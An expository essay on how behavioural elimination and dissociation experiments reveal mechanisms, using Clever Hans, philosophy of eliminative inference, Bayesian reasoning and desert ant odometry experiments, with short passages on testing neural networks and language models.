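# What behavioural elimination and dissociation experiments show about mechanisms in animals and neural networks

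## Clever Hans and the question of how a performance is produced

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic. In the early 1900s his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his right forefoot. He seemed to add, multiply, read German words, give the day of the week for a date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw a tiny, unintended head movement, which the questioner made when the taps reached the right number.

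Psychologists still teach the case because it shows that whether a subject gets the right answer is a separate question from how it does so. Researchers who study animals, patients with brain damage and, more recently, AI systems often have little except behaviour to go on. They infer the mechanism by designing tests on which rival explanations predict different results, or by finding cases in which one ability fails while another survives (a dissociation). Researchers disagree about how much such inferences can establish. Artificial neural networks have changed the dispute because researchers can test a network's behaviour and then examine its internal workings.

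### Pfungst's experiments

Before Pfungst began his experiments, Hans had answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away, which made ordinary fraud unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched the horse and found no tricks. Many people read its report as a judgment on whether Hans could think, but the commission had not asked that question. Carl Stumpf, a Berlin psychologist who had taken part, then began a longer investigation with Pfungst as experimenter. He now asked, "What is the mechanism of the process?" A *mechanism* here is the set of internal parts and steps that produce a performance.

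Pfungst first varied whether anyone present knew the answer, as he explains in *Clever Hans* (1911). He showed Hans numeral cards that no person could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. The two men then told each other their numbers and repeated the problem. Pfungst alternated trials in which someone knew the answer with trials in which no one did, so that tiredness or a bad mood would affect both equally.

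He next used blinders 15 centimetres square to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. The questioner set a problem while standing at the horse's right, within hearing but out of sight, then stepped forward into view and set the same problem again.

| Task | Condition | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Questioner knew the answer | 42 | 98% |
| | Questioner did not know | 49 | 8% |
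| Finding a named word on a row of placards | Questioner knew its place | 14 | 100% |
| | Questioner did not know | 12 | 0% |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Questioners knew the sum | 31 | 29 trials |
| | Questioners did not know | 31 | 3 trials |
| Tapping a number, wearing large blinders | Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| | Hans did not see him | 35 | 6% |
| | Unclear whether he saw | 11 | 18% |

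The blinder trials are an *elimination experiment*, a test designed so that at least one candidate mechanism predicts a different result from the others, so the result can rule it out. If Hans had been calculating, or listening for a whisper, losing sight of the questioner should have made little difference. Hans hated not seeing the questioner and tore at his lines to get a view, but the discomfort of wearing blinders cannot explain his failures, because he wore the same ones in the trials where he scored 89%.

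An earlier series with smaller blinders shows how easily the experiment could have gone wrong. In 39 of its 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted such trials as unsighted. By that count, Hans would have got roughly half of his "unsighted" answers right and would have seemed not to need his eyes.

Hans needed to see, but a questioner standing in full view offers dozens of possible *cues*, pieces of information that could guide the behaviour. By watching von Osten, Pfungst found that people bent forward slightly after asking a question, to look at the hoof, and jerked the head up slightly at the tap they expected to be the last. He then made these movements deliberately. When he leaned forward, Hans began to tap, even if he had asked no question. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped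 20. Stopwatch measurements showed that the horse reacted about 0.3 seconds after the jerk. Back in the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's role, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two of them jerked the head in the same way. The movement was seldom as large as a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed making it, which helps explain why the commission saw nothing.

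Von Osten had tested his theory that Hans heard questions spoken inwardly. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when the sound was supposedly blocked, for instance by ear-muffs, and all 28 right when it was not. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave correct answers in the "deaf" condition too. Pfungst attributed the original result to autosuggestion. Von Osten, whose own body was the source of the cue, expected Hans to fail when the sound was blocked.

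### What Hans's failures showed about horses

Hans's *performance*, meaning what he did on a given test judged against a standard of success, was close to perfect in one condition and very poor in the other. The public argument was about a *capacity*, which is something a system can do, such as adding two numbers, described without saying how it does it. *Competence* is what a system could do under ideal conditions, and a given performance may overstate or understate it. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates both errors with a student who passes by cheating, without the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails from nerves.

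Pfungst's trials show beyond reasonable doubt that Hans was worse at arithmetic than his successes suggested. It is less clear that his failures were an accurate measure of his ability. Pfungst wrote that "Hans can neither read, count nor make calculations". Stumpf went further and took four years of patient, fruitless teaching as support for the old view that animals up to and including the hoofed mammals lack conceptual thought. But Hans had been getting bread and carrots by watching people, and a horse with some weak sense of number would have had no reason to use it. In the sample series of numeral trials that Pfungst printed, every wrong answer is too high (14 for 8, 17 for 10), which is what one would expect of an animal waiting for a signal that does not come. The failures are good evidence about what Hans was doing, but weaker evidence about what he, let alone horses in general, could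 have learned to do. Pfungst was more careful in his closing chapter, where he concluded that Hans had supplied no proof that animals think, but that one stabled, isolated horse was a poor basis for denying that animals in general can.

Later work has not settled whether horses can judge quantity. Miletto Petrazzini (2014), in *Trained Quantity Abilities in Horses (Equus caballus)*, describes two conflicting earlier studies. In one, horses chose the larger number of apples at 1 against 2 and 2 against 3, but not at 4 against 6; in the other, horses failed throughout. Her own subject, a mare named Shanty, learned over 132 trials to prefer four dots to one, even when the total black area was equal. With two dots against four, Shanty's choices were statistically significant only when the larger set also covered more area, but there were so few trials that this was a difference between seven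 correct out of eight and six out of eight. *A systematic review on the effect of individual characteristics and management practices* summarises an experiment by Balestrieri and colleagues that found no discrimination, because most of the horses went left whatever was there, a habit that would hide any sense of quantity they had.

Human cues are also a concern in Shanty's trials. The person who changed the dots stood hidden behind the apparatus, but the person who held and released the horse was merely instructed to give no cue. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, rejects such assurances because Hans's questioners would have given them sincerely. His rule is that nobody who knows the answer should both ask the question and score the response. Comparative psychologists built apparatus to prevent cueing, including a 1930s test box that hid the experimenter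 from the animal, and later turned to computerised testing. Beran complains that many researchers have since forgotten the reason for these precautions. He cites a study in which scent-dog handlers reported more alerts at places where they wrongly believed a target scent was hidden. Beran thinks the handlers' beliefs changed what the dogs did, but from his description, they might also have changed what the handlers reported.

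### Success, information and processing

Claims that a subject succeeded, that it used a particular piece of information, and that it processed that information in a particular way each need their own evidence.

A fair test and an honest count are enough to show that an animal succeeds, and Hans often did. Showing that he used the questioner's head movement required experiments that removed the movement and then supplied it. Pfungst found that Hans's answers went wrong without the movement and followed it when it was supplied. This is the best-supported part of Pfungst's account.

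How Hans turned the sight of a moving head into a decision to stop tapping is harder to say, but his errors help. When the head jerk came slightly late, Hans stopped his foot in mid-air, which spectators had admired as a pupil catching his own mistake. When it came later still, he gave one tap too many. Pfungst concluded that the horse never knew in advance which tap would be the last, which rules out any procedure that fixes the number first and then counts it out. Hans's accuracy also varied with the number. In the first half of Pfungst's sessions he gave 1 correctly 49% of the time, 2 correctly 92% and 7 correctly 53%; in the second half nearly all the differences vanished. Von Osten's results with Hans stayed level throughout, so the improvement was Pfungst's rather than the horse's. When Pfungst took the horse's role with human questioners, the same difficulty with 1 and with large numbers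 appeared, as did the same errors of one unit.

A *signature* is a pattern of errors, limits or timing that some candidate mechanisms predict and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a recent proposal by Taylor and colleagues that researchers on animal minds should look for signatures instead of asking only whether the animal passes a test, because too many mechanisms can produce a pass. Hans's signature still leaves a good deal uncertain, including how he learned. Pfungst believed that the horse had associated certain sights with a few habitual movements because food followed. This is very likely right, but Pfungst had to reconstruct it, because the learning took place in the years before he arrived.

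A standard way to sort such questions is by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to both minds and machines. The *computational* level covers the problem a system solves and what would count as solving it. The *algorithmic* level covers the procedure, including the form in which the system holds its information, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry the procedure out. A cash register solves the problem of addition, which is why the order of the shopping does not affect the bill. It might add digits column by column and carry, or count up one unit at a time, and either procedure could run on gears or on a chip. Von Osten was wrong about Hans at the computational level, because the problem Hans solved was when to stop tapping, not what the sum was. Hans's procedure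 was roughly to start when the person bent and stop when the person rose. Pfungst could only guess at the physical parts, and suspected something in the horse's retina. Most elimination and dissociation experiments investigate the procedure, because it leaves traces in behaviour, while the parts that run it may leave none.

### Artificial neural networks as subjects

An *artificial neural network* is a computer program made up of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the total. The weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. The result, called the unit's *activation*, passes to further units until the last ones give the network's output. The weights typically start out random, so the output is useless at first. In *training*, an automatic procedure runs through many examples, compares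 the output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. People choose the examples, the arrangement of units and the measure of error, but they don't specify how the finished network solves a problem and may not know how it does so.

A *language model* is a network that learns in this way to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train a model further before they release it as an assistant.

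Experimenters can study a neural network much as Pfungst studied Hans, by setting it problems, changing one feature at a time and examining its mistakes. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The researchers who ran the test had predicted such a gap from the model's training, because 30 is more common than 29 in written text. The gap is evidence against the idea that the model was simply counting, much as Hans's trouble with the number 1 was evidence against the idea that he was. Networks can also pass a test by a *shortcut*, a method that does not need the capacity the test is meant to measure. Hans's reliance on the questioner's head movements is a fair example of a shortcut in an animal.

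A researcher who has a neural network's files can read every weight and activation, run the same input twice from the same starting state, and change a single number to see what follows. None of this was possible with Hans, who could not be returned to the state he was in before a trial and might have learned something from each one. According to Millière and Rathkopf, looking inside is the most direct way to find out whether a failure reflects missing competence or some interfering factor. This matters more for networks than for people, because psychologists who test people can draw on extensive background knowledge about how people work, and little of it is certain to hold for a language model. But many companies keep the weights of their leading systems private, as Ku and colleagues point out, so outsiders can study only the systems' behaviour. Even researchers who have the files must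 still work out what procedure the billions of weights carry out.

### Elimination by the experimenter and by the subject

In an elimination experiment, the scientist rules out hypotheses about the subject. This differs from *reasoning by exclusion*, a capacity the subject itself may have to rule out options in the world. Hans's case involves only the first and doesn't require the horse to have ruled anything out.

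*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* describes the usual test of the capacity. An experimenter secretly hides food under one of two opaque cups, briefly lifts the empty one and lets the animal choose. An animal that takes the other cup may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", an argument known as the disjunctive syllogism. Great apes, several parrots and other species choose correctly. But *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* lists two less demanding ways to succeed. The animal might avoid the cup it has just seen empty and take the only one left, without considering where the food is. Or it might hold two unconnected guesses, "maybe A" and "maybe B", and drop the false one without becoming any surer of the other.

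To find out whether an animal can reason by elimination, a scientist has to rule out other explanations for its choices. In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes'*, Call added a third cup, so that avoiding the empty one still left two to choose from, and concluded that avoidance does not account for what the apes did. It is harder to rule out that an animal makes a separate guess about each cup. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports Mody and Carey's objection that a parrot might infer only that a cup *might* hold the food, not that it *has to*. The four-cup test that Jones and Call (2025) gave to great apes in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* addresses this objection. The cups stand in two pairs with one reward in each pair, and the experimenter shows that one cup is empty. Its partner must then hold a reward,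 while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. An animal that has drawn this inference should take the partner, whereas one making separate guesses would have no reason to prefer any of the three remaining cups.

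## The logic of ruling out rivals

A scientist who rules out explanations of an animal's behaviour relies on the disjunctive syllogism, the same argument that researchers use the cup tests to look for in apes. Philosophers call this use of it *eliminative inference*. Many readers of the 1904 report on Clever Hans reasoned, in effect, that either someone was using a trainer's tricks or the horse could think, and since the commission had found no tricks, the horse could think. Their logic was valid, but they had not considered the unintended signals that Pfungst later found.

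For a mechanism B with a single rival A, the whole argument runs:

1. The list of candidates, A and B, contains the true mechanism.
2. If A were the mechanism, and the auxiliary assumptions held, the experiment would give a certain result.
3. That result did not occur.
4. The auxiliary assumptions held.
5. Therefore B is the mechanism.

An *auxiliary assumption* is something the experimenter takes for granted to derive a prediction from a hypothesis, for instance that the animal is hungry enough to try. If all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But the experimenter needs a complete list of candidates to show that B is true, though not to show that A is false. B also need not have predicted anything, because it is accepted only when no other candidate is left.

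### Strong inference

The biophysicist John Platt thought scientists should reason this way every day. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing much faster than other fields mainly because of their method. Researchers in those fields thought up several hypotheses, devised an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, ran it cleanly, then divided the surviving hypotheses into finer ones and began again. For example, once Watson and Crick had proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and found that the strands separate. Platt wanted scientists to consider several hypotheses partly because, as the geologist T. C. Chamberlin had argued, a scientist with only one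 grows fond of it and starts forcing the facts to fit.

Platt knew that listing the possible explanations takes invention, and he repeated Karl Popper's warning that a later explanation may turn out as good or better. He was still optimistic, and quoted the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a meeting of biologists that there were "only about 5 different ways, not 50" in which proteins could be made. Platt modelled the procedure on the chemistry textbook table for identifying an unknown sample, in which the student adds a reagent, looks at the colour and moves to the next step. That table works because its author already knew which substances might be in the tube, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the ways a horse could tell when to stop tapping.

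The first premise assumes that the candidates exclude each other, and another of Platt's examples shows that they may not. Alexander Rich asked whether DNA has two strands or three and found that it can have either, depending on the concentration of ions. A biologist who saw two strands in one solution and ruled out three would have been wrong. The same problem arises in animals through *redundancy*, which means having more than one mechanism that can do the same job. An animal might use A when A's cue is present and fall back on B when it is missing. If the animal still succeeds after the experimenter removes the cue, it can manage without A, but it may still use A under ordinary conditions.

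### Which assumption failed?

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction in physics cannot refute a single hypothesis. Every prediction follows from many hypotheses together, so its failure shows only that something in the group is wrong. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Many physicists thought this refuted the particle hypothesis, but Duhem replied that it refuted Newton's system as a whole, including his assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles. A determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed the other assumptions.

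When a prediction fails, the error can be in the theory or in another assumption used to make the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of each from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity.

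Duhem thought hypotheses were easier to test in physiology than in physics. His example was an experimenter who cuts the front root of a spinal nerve to see whether movement is lost while feeling remains. Later philosophers have mostly extended his argument about physics to every science, and it seems to apply especially to experiments on behaviour. Blinders test whether a horse uses sight only if they block its view, do not upset it, and leave it able to hear the question. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose from the symptoms of a whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. A psychologist who can observe only behaviour is also in the doctor's position.

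Yet an experimenter can test many auxiliary assumptions, and that is the main purpose of control conditions. Pfungst's blinder trials included such a control, but von Osten's ear-muff trials did not, and he wrongly assumed that his own expectations made no difference to the horse. Duhem's argument shows that some auxiliary assumption could always be at fault, but it gives no reason to think that one is at fault in a given experiment. A critic who claims that one is should explain which one and how it produced the result.

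### Where the risk lies

The philosopher John Norton defends elimination against this kind of scepticism. Every inference that goes beyond the evidence carries a risk, and Norton (1994) argues in *Science and Certainty* that elimination confines the risk to premises that people can examine. Suppose someone sees several black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black. The conclusion relies on the rule that what holds of observed cases holds of the rest, and it is very hard to say how reliable that rule is. If we add the premise that all ravens share one colour, the black ravens rule out every other colour. The only risk is then that the added premise is false, which a biologist can investigate.

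Norton's best case comes from physics. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the heat radiation of a perfectly absorbing body. His derivation let the sources of the radiation hold energy only in the amounts 0, *hν*, 2*hν*, 3*hν* and so on, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. The formula fitted well, but a less drastic theory might have fitted as well, so the fit did not prove that energy comes in steps. Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré ruled out such alternatives in 1911 and 1912. They assumed little more than that the radiation consists of a great many parts exchanging energy in equilibrium, and showed that any theory of this kind needs a discontinuity if the total energy is to be finite. Norton counts this as a counterexample to the strongest version of Duhem's thesis, since no adjustment elsewhere in classical physics could rescue continuous energies.

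Ehrenfest and Poincaré could do this because they had a mathematical description of a whole class of theories, including ones nobody had written down. Psychologists seldom have anything comparable. Norton advises making the list very large, so that it rests on a weak and uncontroversial premise. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, objects that size cannot be what matters, because a list of every logically possible hypothesis is sure to contain the truth but is too permissive for the evidence to narrow it to anything interesting. A useful list must leave some hypotheses out, and the scientist needs evidence that the omissions are safe. McCoy complains that Norton offers confidence here instead of evidence, and the complaint seems right.

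### Unconceived alternatives

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to distrust lists of rival explanations. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating every rival they could think of, and later scientists have preferred one that their predecessors had not considered. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, describes Stanford's main cases, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin supposed that parents' features directly cause those of their offspring, and did not consider that hereditary material might cause both. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, at least when they theorise about things remote from ordinary experience.

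Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, accepts elimination in some cases. He gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it, and a sensible detective need not worry about a sixth. Magnus wants each use of elimination judged by whether the people involved had good reason to think they had considered every serious possibility.

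Two other replies concern the historical evidence. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that Stanford's cases are about individuals, and that the scientific community soon found the alternatives that Darwin and his contemporaries had missed. Ruhmkorff adds that people may be bad at noticing alternatives even if there isn't always one to notice. Stanford drew his cases from theories that scientists later abandoned, so each was almost bound to include an overlooked alternative. These are good reasons to doubt that there is always a serious alternative left to find. But they do little to show that a particular list of rivals is complete, and the appeal to the wider community is weak where only one or two laboratories work on a species.

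James Woodward gives a more practical reply in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* (2024). He argues that good scientists generate alternatives and look for evidence that separates them, rather than waiting for unconceived ones to turn up, and that a long search that finds none is some evidence that none exists. He also recommends claiming less. A claim about what depends on what, within stated conditions, has fewer rivals than a claim about what a thing fundamentally is. "Hans's stopping depends on the questioner's head movement" is one such modest claim, and it would still hold if we completely changed our minds about how horses process what they see.

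A rival explanation does not count against a conclusion merely because it is possible. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), which discusses when a system's successes justify attributing a further capacity to it, allows that an explanation can be well supported while some imaginable alternative remains. But if both explanations predict exactly the observed successes, those successes favour neither, and the support has to come from other evidence, such as how the system developed or how it performs when it has to learn something new.

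### Probabilities in place of exclusion

Behaviour varies from trial to trial, so a hypothesis about an animal usually makes a result more or less probable rather than ruling it out. The *catch-all* is the hypothesis that the true mechanism is none of those listed. Suppose that before an experiment a researcher gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2. (Comparative psychologists often start by giving learned association a much higher probability than its rivals, in the spirit of Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain the behaviour.) The experiment removes the cue that A relies on, and the animal succeeds anyway. The probability of that result is 0.05 if A is true, 0.9 if B is true, and an unknown *u* if the catch-all is true.

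By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is its starting probability times the probability of the result under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products for all three hypotheses. The products are 0.025 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.2*u* for the catch-all.

| Probability of the result under the catch-all (*u*) | A afterwards | B afterwards | Catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
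| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The probability of A falls below 0.1 whatever *u* is, so the experiment is strong evidence against A. Whether it establishes B depends on *u*. The odds of B against the catch-all are 0.27 to 0.2*u* and don't depend on A. If *u* is 0.9, those odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as before the experiment. The probability of B still rises from 0.3 to 0.57, but only because B and the catch-all share the probability that A lost.

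Even a result that was impossible under A would raise B's probability to at most 0.6 in that case. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the general formula: without evidence against the catch-all, B's maximum probability is its starting probability divided by the sum of the starting probabilities of B and the catch-all, here 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2). If Stanford is right that there is probably an unlisted theory at least as plausible as the best listed one, the maximum is about one half.

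The conclusion therefore depends on *u*, which researchers seldom know. It is the average probability of the result under all the unlisted mechanisms, weighted by how plausible each one is, so calculating it would require listing them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues more broadly, in *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence* (2000), that formal theories of evidence require information scientists generally lack, such as an exhaustive set of hypotheses.

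When B predicts something very specific, though, a researcher can sometimes argue that *u* is small without listing the rivals. Pfungst asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until the twentieth tap, and Hans tapped 20 times. Most conceivable mechanisms would have produced 20 only by coincidence. The unlisted rivals that could also explain such a result are mostly similar to the favoured hypothesis, such as the possibility that Hans watched the questioner's trunk instead of the head.

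Repeating the same experiment helps less than one might expect. Suppose that half of the catch-all consists of mechanisms that make the result 90% probable and half of mechanisms that make it 10% probable. Then *u* is 0.5 the first time. Once the result has occurred, the first kind make up nine tenths of the catch-all, and *u* rises to 0.82. A second success therefore raises the probability of B from 0.68 to only 0.74. A different experiment, for which B and the surviving rivals predict different results, could raise it much more. Smeenk (2026), in *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, finds this pattern in tests of Einstein's theory of gravity. A test in one set of conditions can't distinguish between theories that give similar results there, so physicists test them in other conditions, from the solar system to gravitational waves.

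Duhem's problem also affects the calculation. The 0.05 for A might come from a 1% chance of the result if the auxiliary assumptions hold and an 80% chance if they fail, with a 5% chance that they fail. A sceptic who puts the chance of failure at 30% gets 0.25 instead. With *u* at 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, A then keeps a probability of 0.25 and B reaches only 0.55. Two researchers can therefore agree about the data and the logic but disagree about the animal, because one trusts the auxiliary assumptions less.

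In *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference*, Forber (2011) argues that statistical evidence of this sort changes what elimination is for. On his view, strict, deductive elimination helps to frame a testing problem by settling which hypotheses are worth comparing, and statistical evidence then bears on the comparison. McCoy points out that if we treat the choice of candidates as a practical matter, any conclusion holds only on the assumption that the right candidates were chosen. That limitation seems acceptable for most behavioural research. A paper can report, as a real finding, that B explains its results far better than A without claiming to have ruled out the catch-all.

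### When a list can be trusted

Physical limits on information give some of the most dependable lists of rivals. McCoy mentions the search for a lost aircraft, where the searchers have good reason to think the aircraft is within a certain area. Pfungst set a similar limit when he and von Osten each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that neither man knew the sum or could signal it by any means. The experiment therefore removed every form of human cueing at once, including forms that Pfungst had not imagined. Lists of the senses are less dependable, because animals may have senses that people lack. An experimenter who tested only the five human senses would miss the magnetic sense of some birds.

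People can also trust a list of rivals when they designed the thing they are studying. The maker of a cash register knows which procedures it could be running. Woodward notes that researchers in a randomised experiment assign the treatment by lot, which rules out a hidden factor that both influenced who got it and caused the outcome. Engineers design artificial neural networks only in part. They can list everything that enters the network, which limits the information it could use, but they have no list of the procedures that training might produce.

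Two hypotheses cover every possibility if one is the denial of the other. Either Hans used vision on these trials or he did not, and no unconceived alternative can upset this division. Pfungst's blinders settled the question, but the answer is not very informative. "Uses vision" covers reading the numerals, watching the questioner's head and watching the crowd. "Does not use vision" is even less informative, because it covers so many different mechanisms that it predicts almost nothing specific. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes this point about the hypothesis that the earth's rotation completely explains the sun's apparent motion across the sky. The denial of that hypothesis includes the possibility that the earth and the sun both move, so an astronomer cannot test it as though it were a theory.

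An experimenter can still make progress by asking a series of such questions, much as in Platt's tree. Pfungst asked whether Hans needed someone present who knew the answer, whether he needed to see that person, and whether he knew in advance which tap would be the last. He did not know in advance, which counted against every procedure that requires this knowledge, including ones nobody had described. But this result did not identify the signal, so Pfungst had to watch the questioner to find it.

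## Taking away or distorting one cue: how desert ants measure distance

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for food on North African salt pans where there may be no landmarks. A forager can travel as far as 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, yet after finding food it runs straight home instead of retracing its route. It does this by *path integration*, keeping a running sum of the direction and length of every stretch it walks. An ant that has gone 30 metres north and then 40 metres east is 50 metres from its nest. It has never walked the direct route home, and can find it only if it has measured both stretches. It gets direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Biologists took much longer to find out how it measures distance.

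To study distance alone, researchers train desert ants to walk from the nest to a feeder along a straight channel. They catch an ant at the feeder, move it to a parallel channel and release it with a crumb in its jaws. The ant runs in the direction of home, makes an abrupt U-turn and paces back and forth around the spot where the nest should be. The ant can't see or smell a nest there, so the centre of its search shows how far it judged it had to go.

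The four main candidates for how desert ants measure distance were walking time, energy used, leg movements, and *optic flow*, the motion of the visual scene across the eye as an animal moves.

### Energy, time and optic flow

The energy hypothesis came from research on honeybees, which signal the distance of food to their nestmates by dancing in the hive. In 1952 Heran and Wanke studied bees that foraged on steep slopes and proposed that a bee measures distance by the energy it spends in flight. Decades later Esch and Burns trained bees to visit feeders on a tall building and on a balloon. Flying upward takes more energy, so under this hypothesis the dances should have signalled a longer trip, but they signalled a shorter one. Measuring distance by optic flow would produce this error, because the ground moves more slowly across the eyes of a bee that flies higher.

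Other researchers flew bees through patterned tunnels in which they could control the amount of flow. Seidl, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Desert ants*, describe how these researchers used the bees' dances to measure the effect of flow on their distance estimates. The tunnel bees flew at about 0.25 metres per second, compared with 8 or more outdoors. The two lines of work reach different conclusions about whether flow from the ground or from the sides matters more, but both count against the energy hypothesis.

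Ants do not seem to measure distance by the energy they use either. Carrying loads of up to four times their body weight does not change their homing distance, as Ronacher and Wehner (1995) note in *Desert ants Cataglyphis fortis use self-induced optic flow to measure distances travelled*. Because heavy loads slow ants down, this result also counts against a timer. A timer had been a serious candidate because unburdened ants walk at a nearly constant speed, so their walking time is usually proportional to the distance they cover.

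Ronacher and Wehner's experiment tested optic flow. They trained ants to walk 10 metres over a transparent floor with stationary black and white stripes beneath it, then moved the stripes while the ants walked home. Stripes that move in the same direction as the ant pass under it more slowly, so an ant that relies on optic flow should walk too far. If the ant's speed is *v* and the stripes' speed is *p*, the predicted distance in metres is 10*v*/(*v* − *p*). An ant walking at 25 centimetres per second over stripes moving in the same direction at 15.5 centimetres per second should walk 26 metres.

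The ants ran further when the stripes moved with them and stopped sooner when the stripes moved against them, but the errors were smaller than predicted. When the stripes moved in the same direction as a slow ant but faster, the flow reversed. An ant guided by flow alone should then have turned round, but none did. Ronacher and Wehner pointed out that the stripes filled only part of the ants' view and kept moving when an ant stopped, so the test may have understated the effect of flow.

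Ronacher's group later tested flow from the sides. They trained ants in a channel 20 centimetres wide with striped walls and sent them home through channels 10 or 5 centimetres wide. Walls at half the distance move across the eye twice as fast, so ants that used this flow to measure distance should have stopped halfway home in the 10-centimetre channel and a quarter of the way home in the 5-centimetre one. The ants walked the full distance at their usual speed.

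Removing the optic flow altogether also had little effect on accuracy. Ronacher and Wehner painted over the lower half of the eyes of ten ants, which still judged the distance about as well as the others. Thiélin-Bescond and Beugnon (2005) found in *Vision-independent odometry in the ant Cataglyphis cursor* that another species, *Cataglyphis cursor*, gauges distance accurately in complete darkness.

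That left the legs, which Henri Piéron had suggested in 1904. But they were favoured mainly because the other candidates had failed, and Ronacher and Wehner had already given a reason to distrust that reasoning. An ant with several ways of measuring distance might compensate with the others when an experimenter disturbs one.

### Stilts and stumps

Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the leg hypothesis in experiments published in 2006 and 2007. If an ant measures distance by adding up its strides, changing the length of its legs at the feeder should make it misjudge the distance home. It should take the same number of strides as on the way out, and so walk past the nest if its legs were lengthened or stop before reaching it if they were shortened.

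The researchers trained ants over 10 metres in a channel with plain grey walls and a floor of fine sand, to minimise optic flow. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts. They shortened other ants' legs to stumps by removing the feet or cutting through the middle of the shin. Each ant then took a piece of food and went into a test channel 24 metres long. The researchers recorded where it made the first six turns of its search and took the median position as the centre of the search.

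Afterwards the researchers put the ants back in the nest. Ants that returned to the feeder on a later day had made the outward trip on their altered legs, and the researchers tested them again. Each group had 25 ants.

| Legs | Predicted from stride length | Legs altered at the feeder | Same altered legs both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | | 10.20 m (unaltered) | |
| Stilts | 13.4 m | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
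| Stumps, feet removed | 8.7 m | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Stumps, shins cut | 7.4 m | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The second test is an essential control because the ants still had bristles glued to their legs, or were missing part of their legs, yet searched in about the right place. Injury and discomfort therefore cannot explain the errors in the first test. Injury would also be unlikely to make an ant run 50% farther than it needed to.

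Ants take longer strides when they walk faster, so the predictions had to account for speed. For the 2007 analysis, the researchers filmed a separate set of ants at 250 frames per second and compared stride lengths at 20 strides per second, correcting for body size. At that rate, strides on stilts were 31.5% longer than normal. Their 2006 analysis was less convincing. It put the increase at only 13.9%, far too little to explain a 50% overshoot, and the researchers explained the rest by assuming that ants on stilts walked at 0.48 metres per second, when they had actually walked at 0.29.

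Those speeds help rule out the possibility that the ants measure distance by timing their walk. Normal ants walked at 0.31 metres per second, so they took about 32 seconds to cover 10 metres. In that time, an ant on stilts would cover 9.4 metres, and an ant with cut shins, walking at 0.14 metres per second, would cover 4.5. The ants with cut shins actually walked 5.75 metres, which is too close to 4.5 to rule out a timer on its own. But the ants on stilts walked more slowly than normal and still went 5 metres too far.

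If ants measured distance by the energy they used, the expected result would be harder to work out, because nobody measured how much energy the altered ants used. Energy use could explain the overshoot only if walking on stilts took a third less energy per metre than normal walking. This seems very unlikely, since the bristles and glue added about 56% to the weight of the legs.

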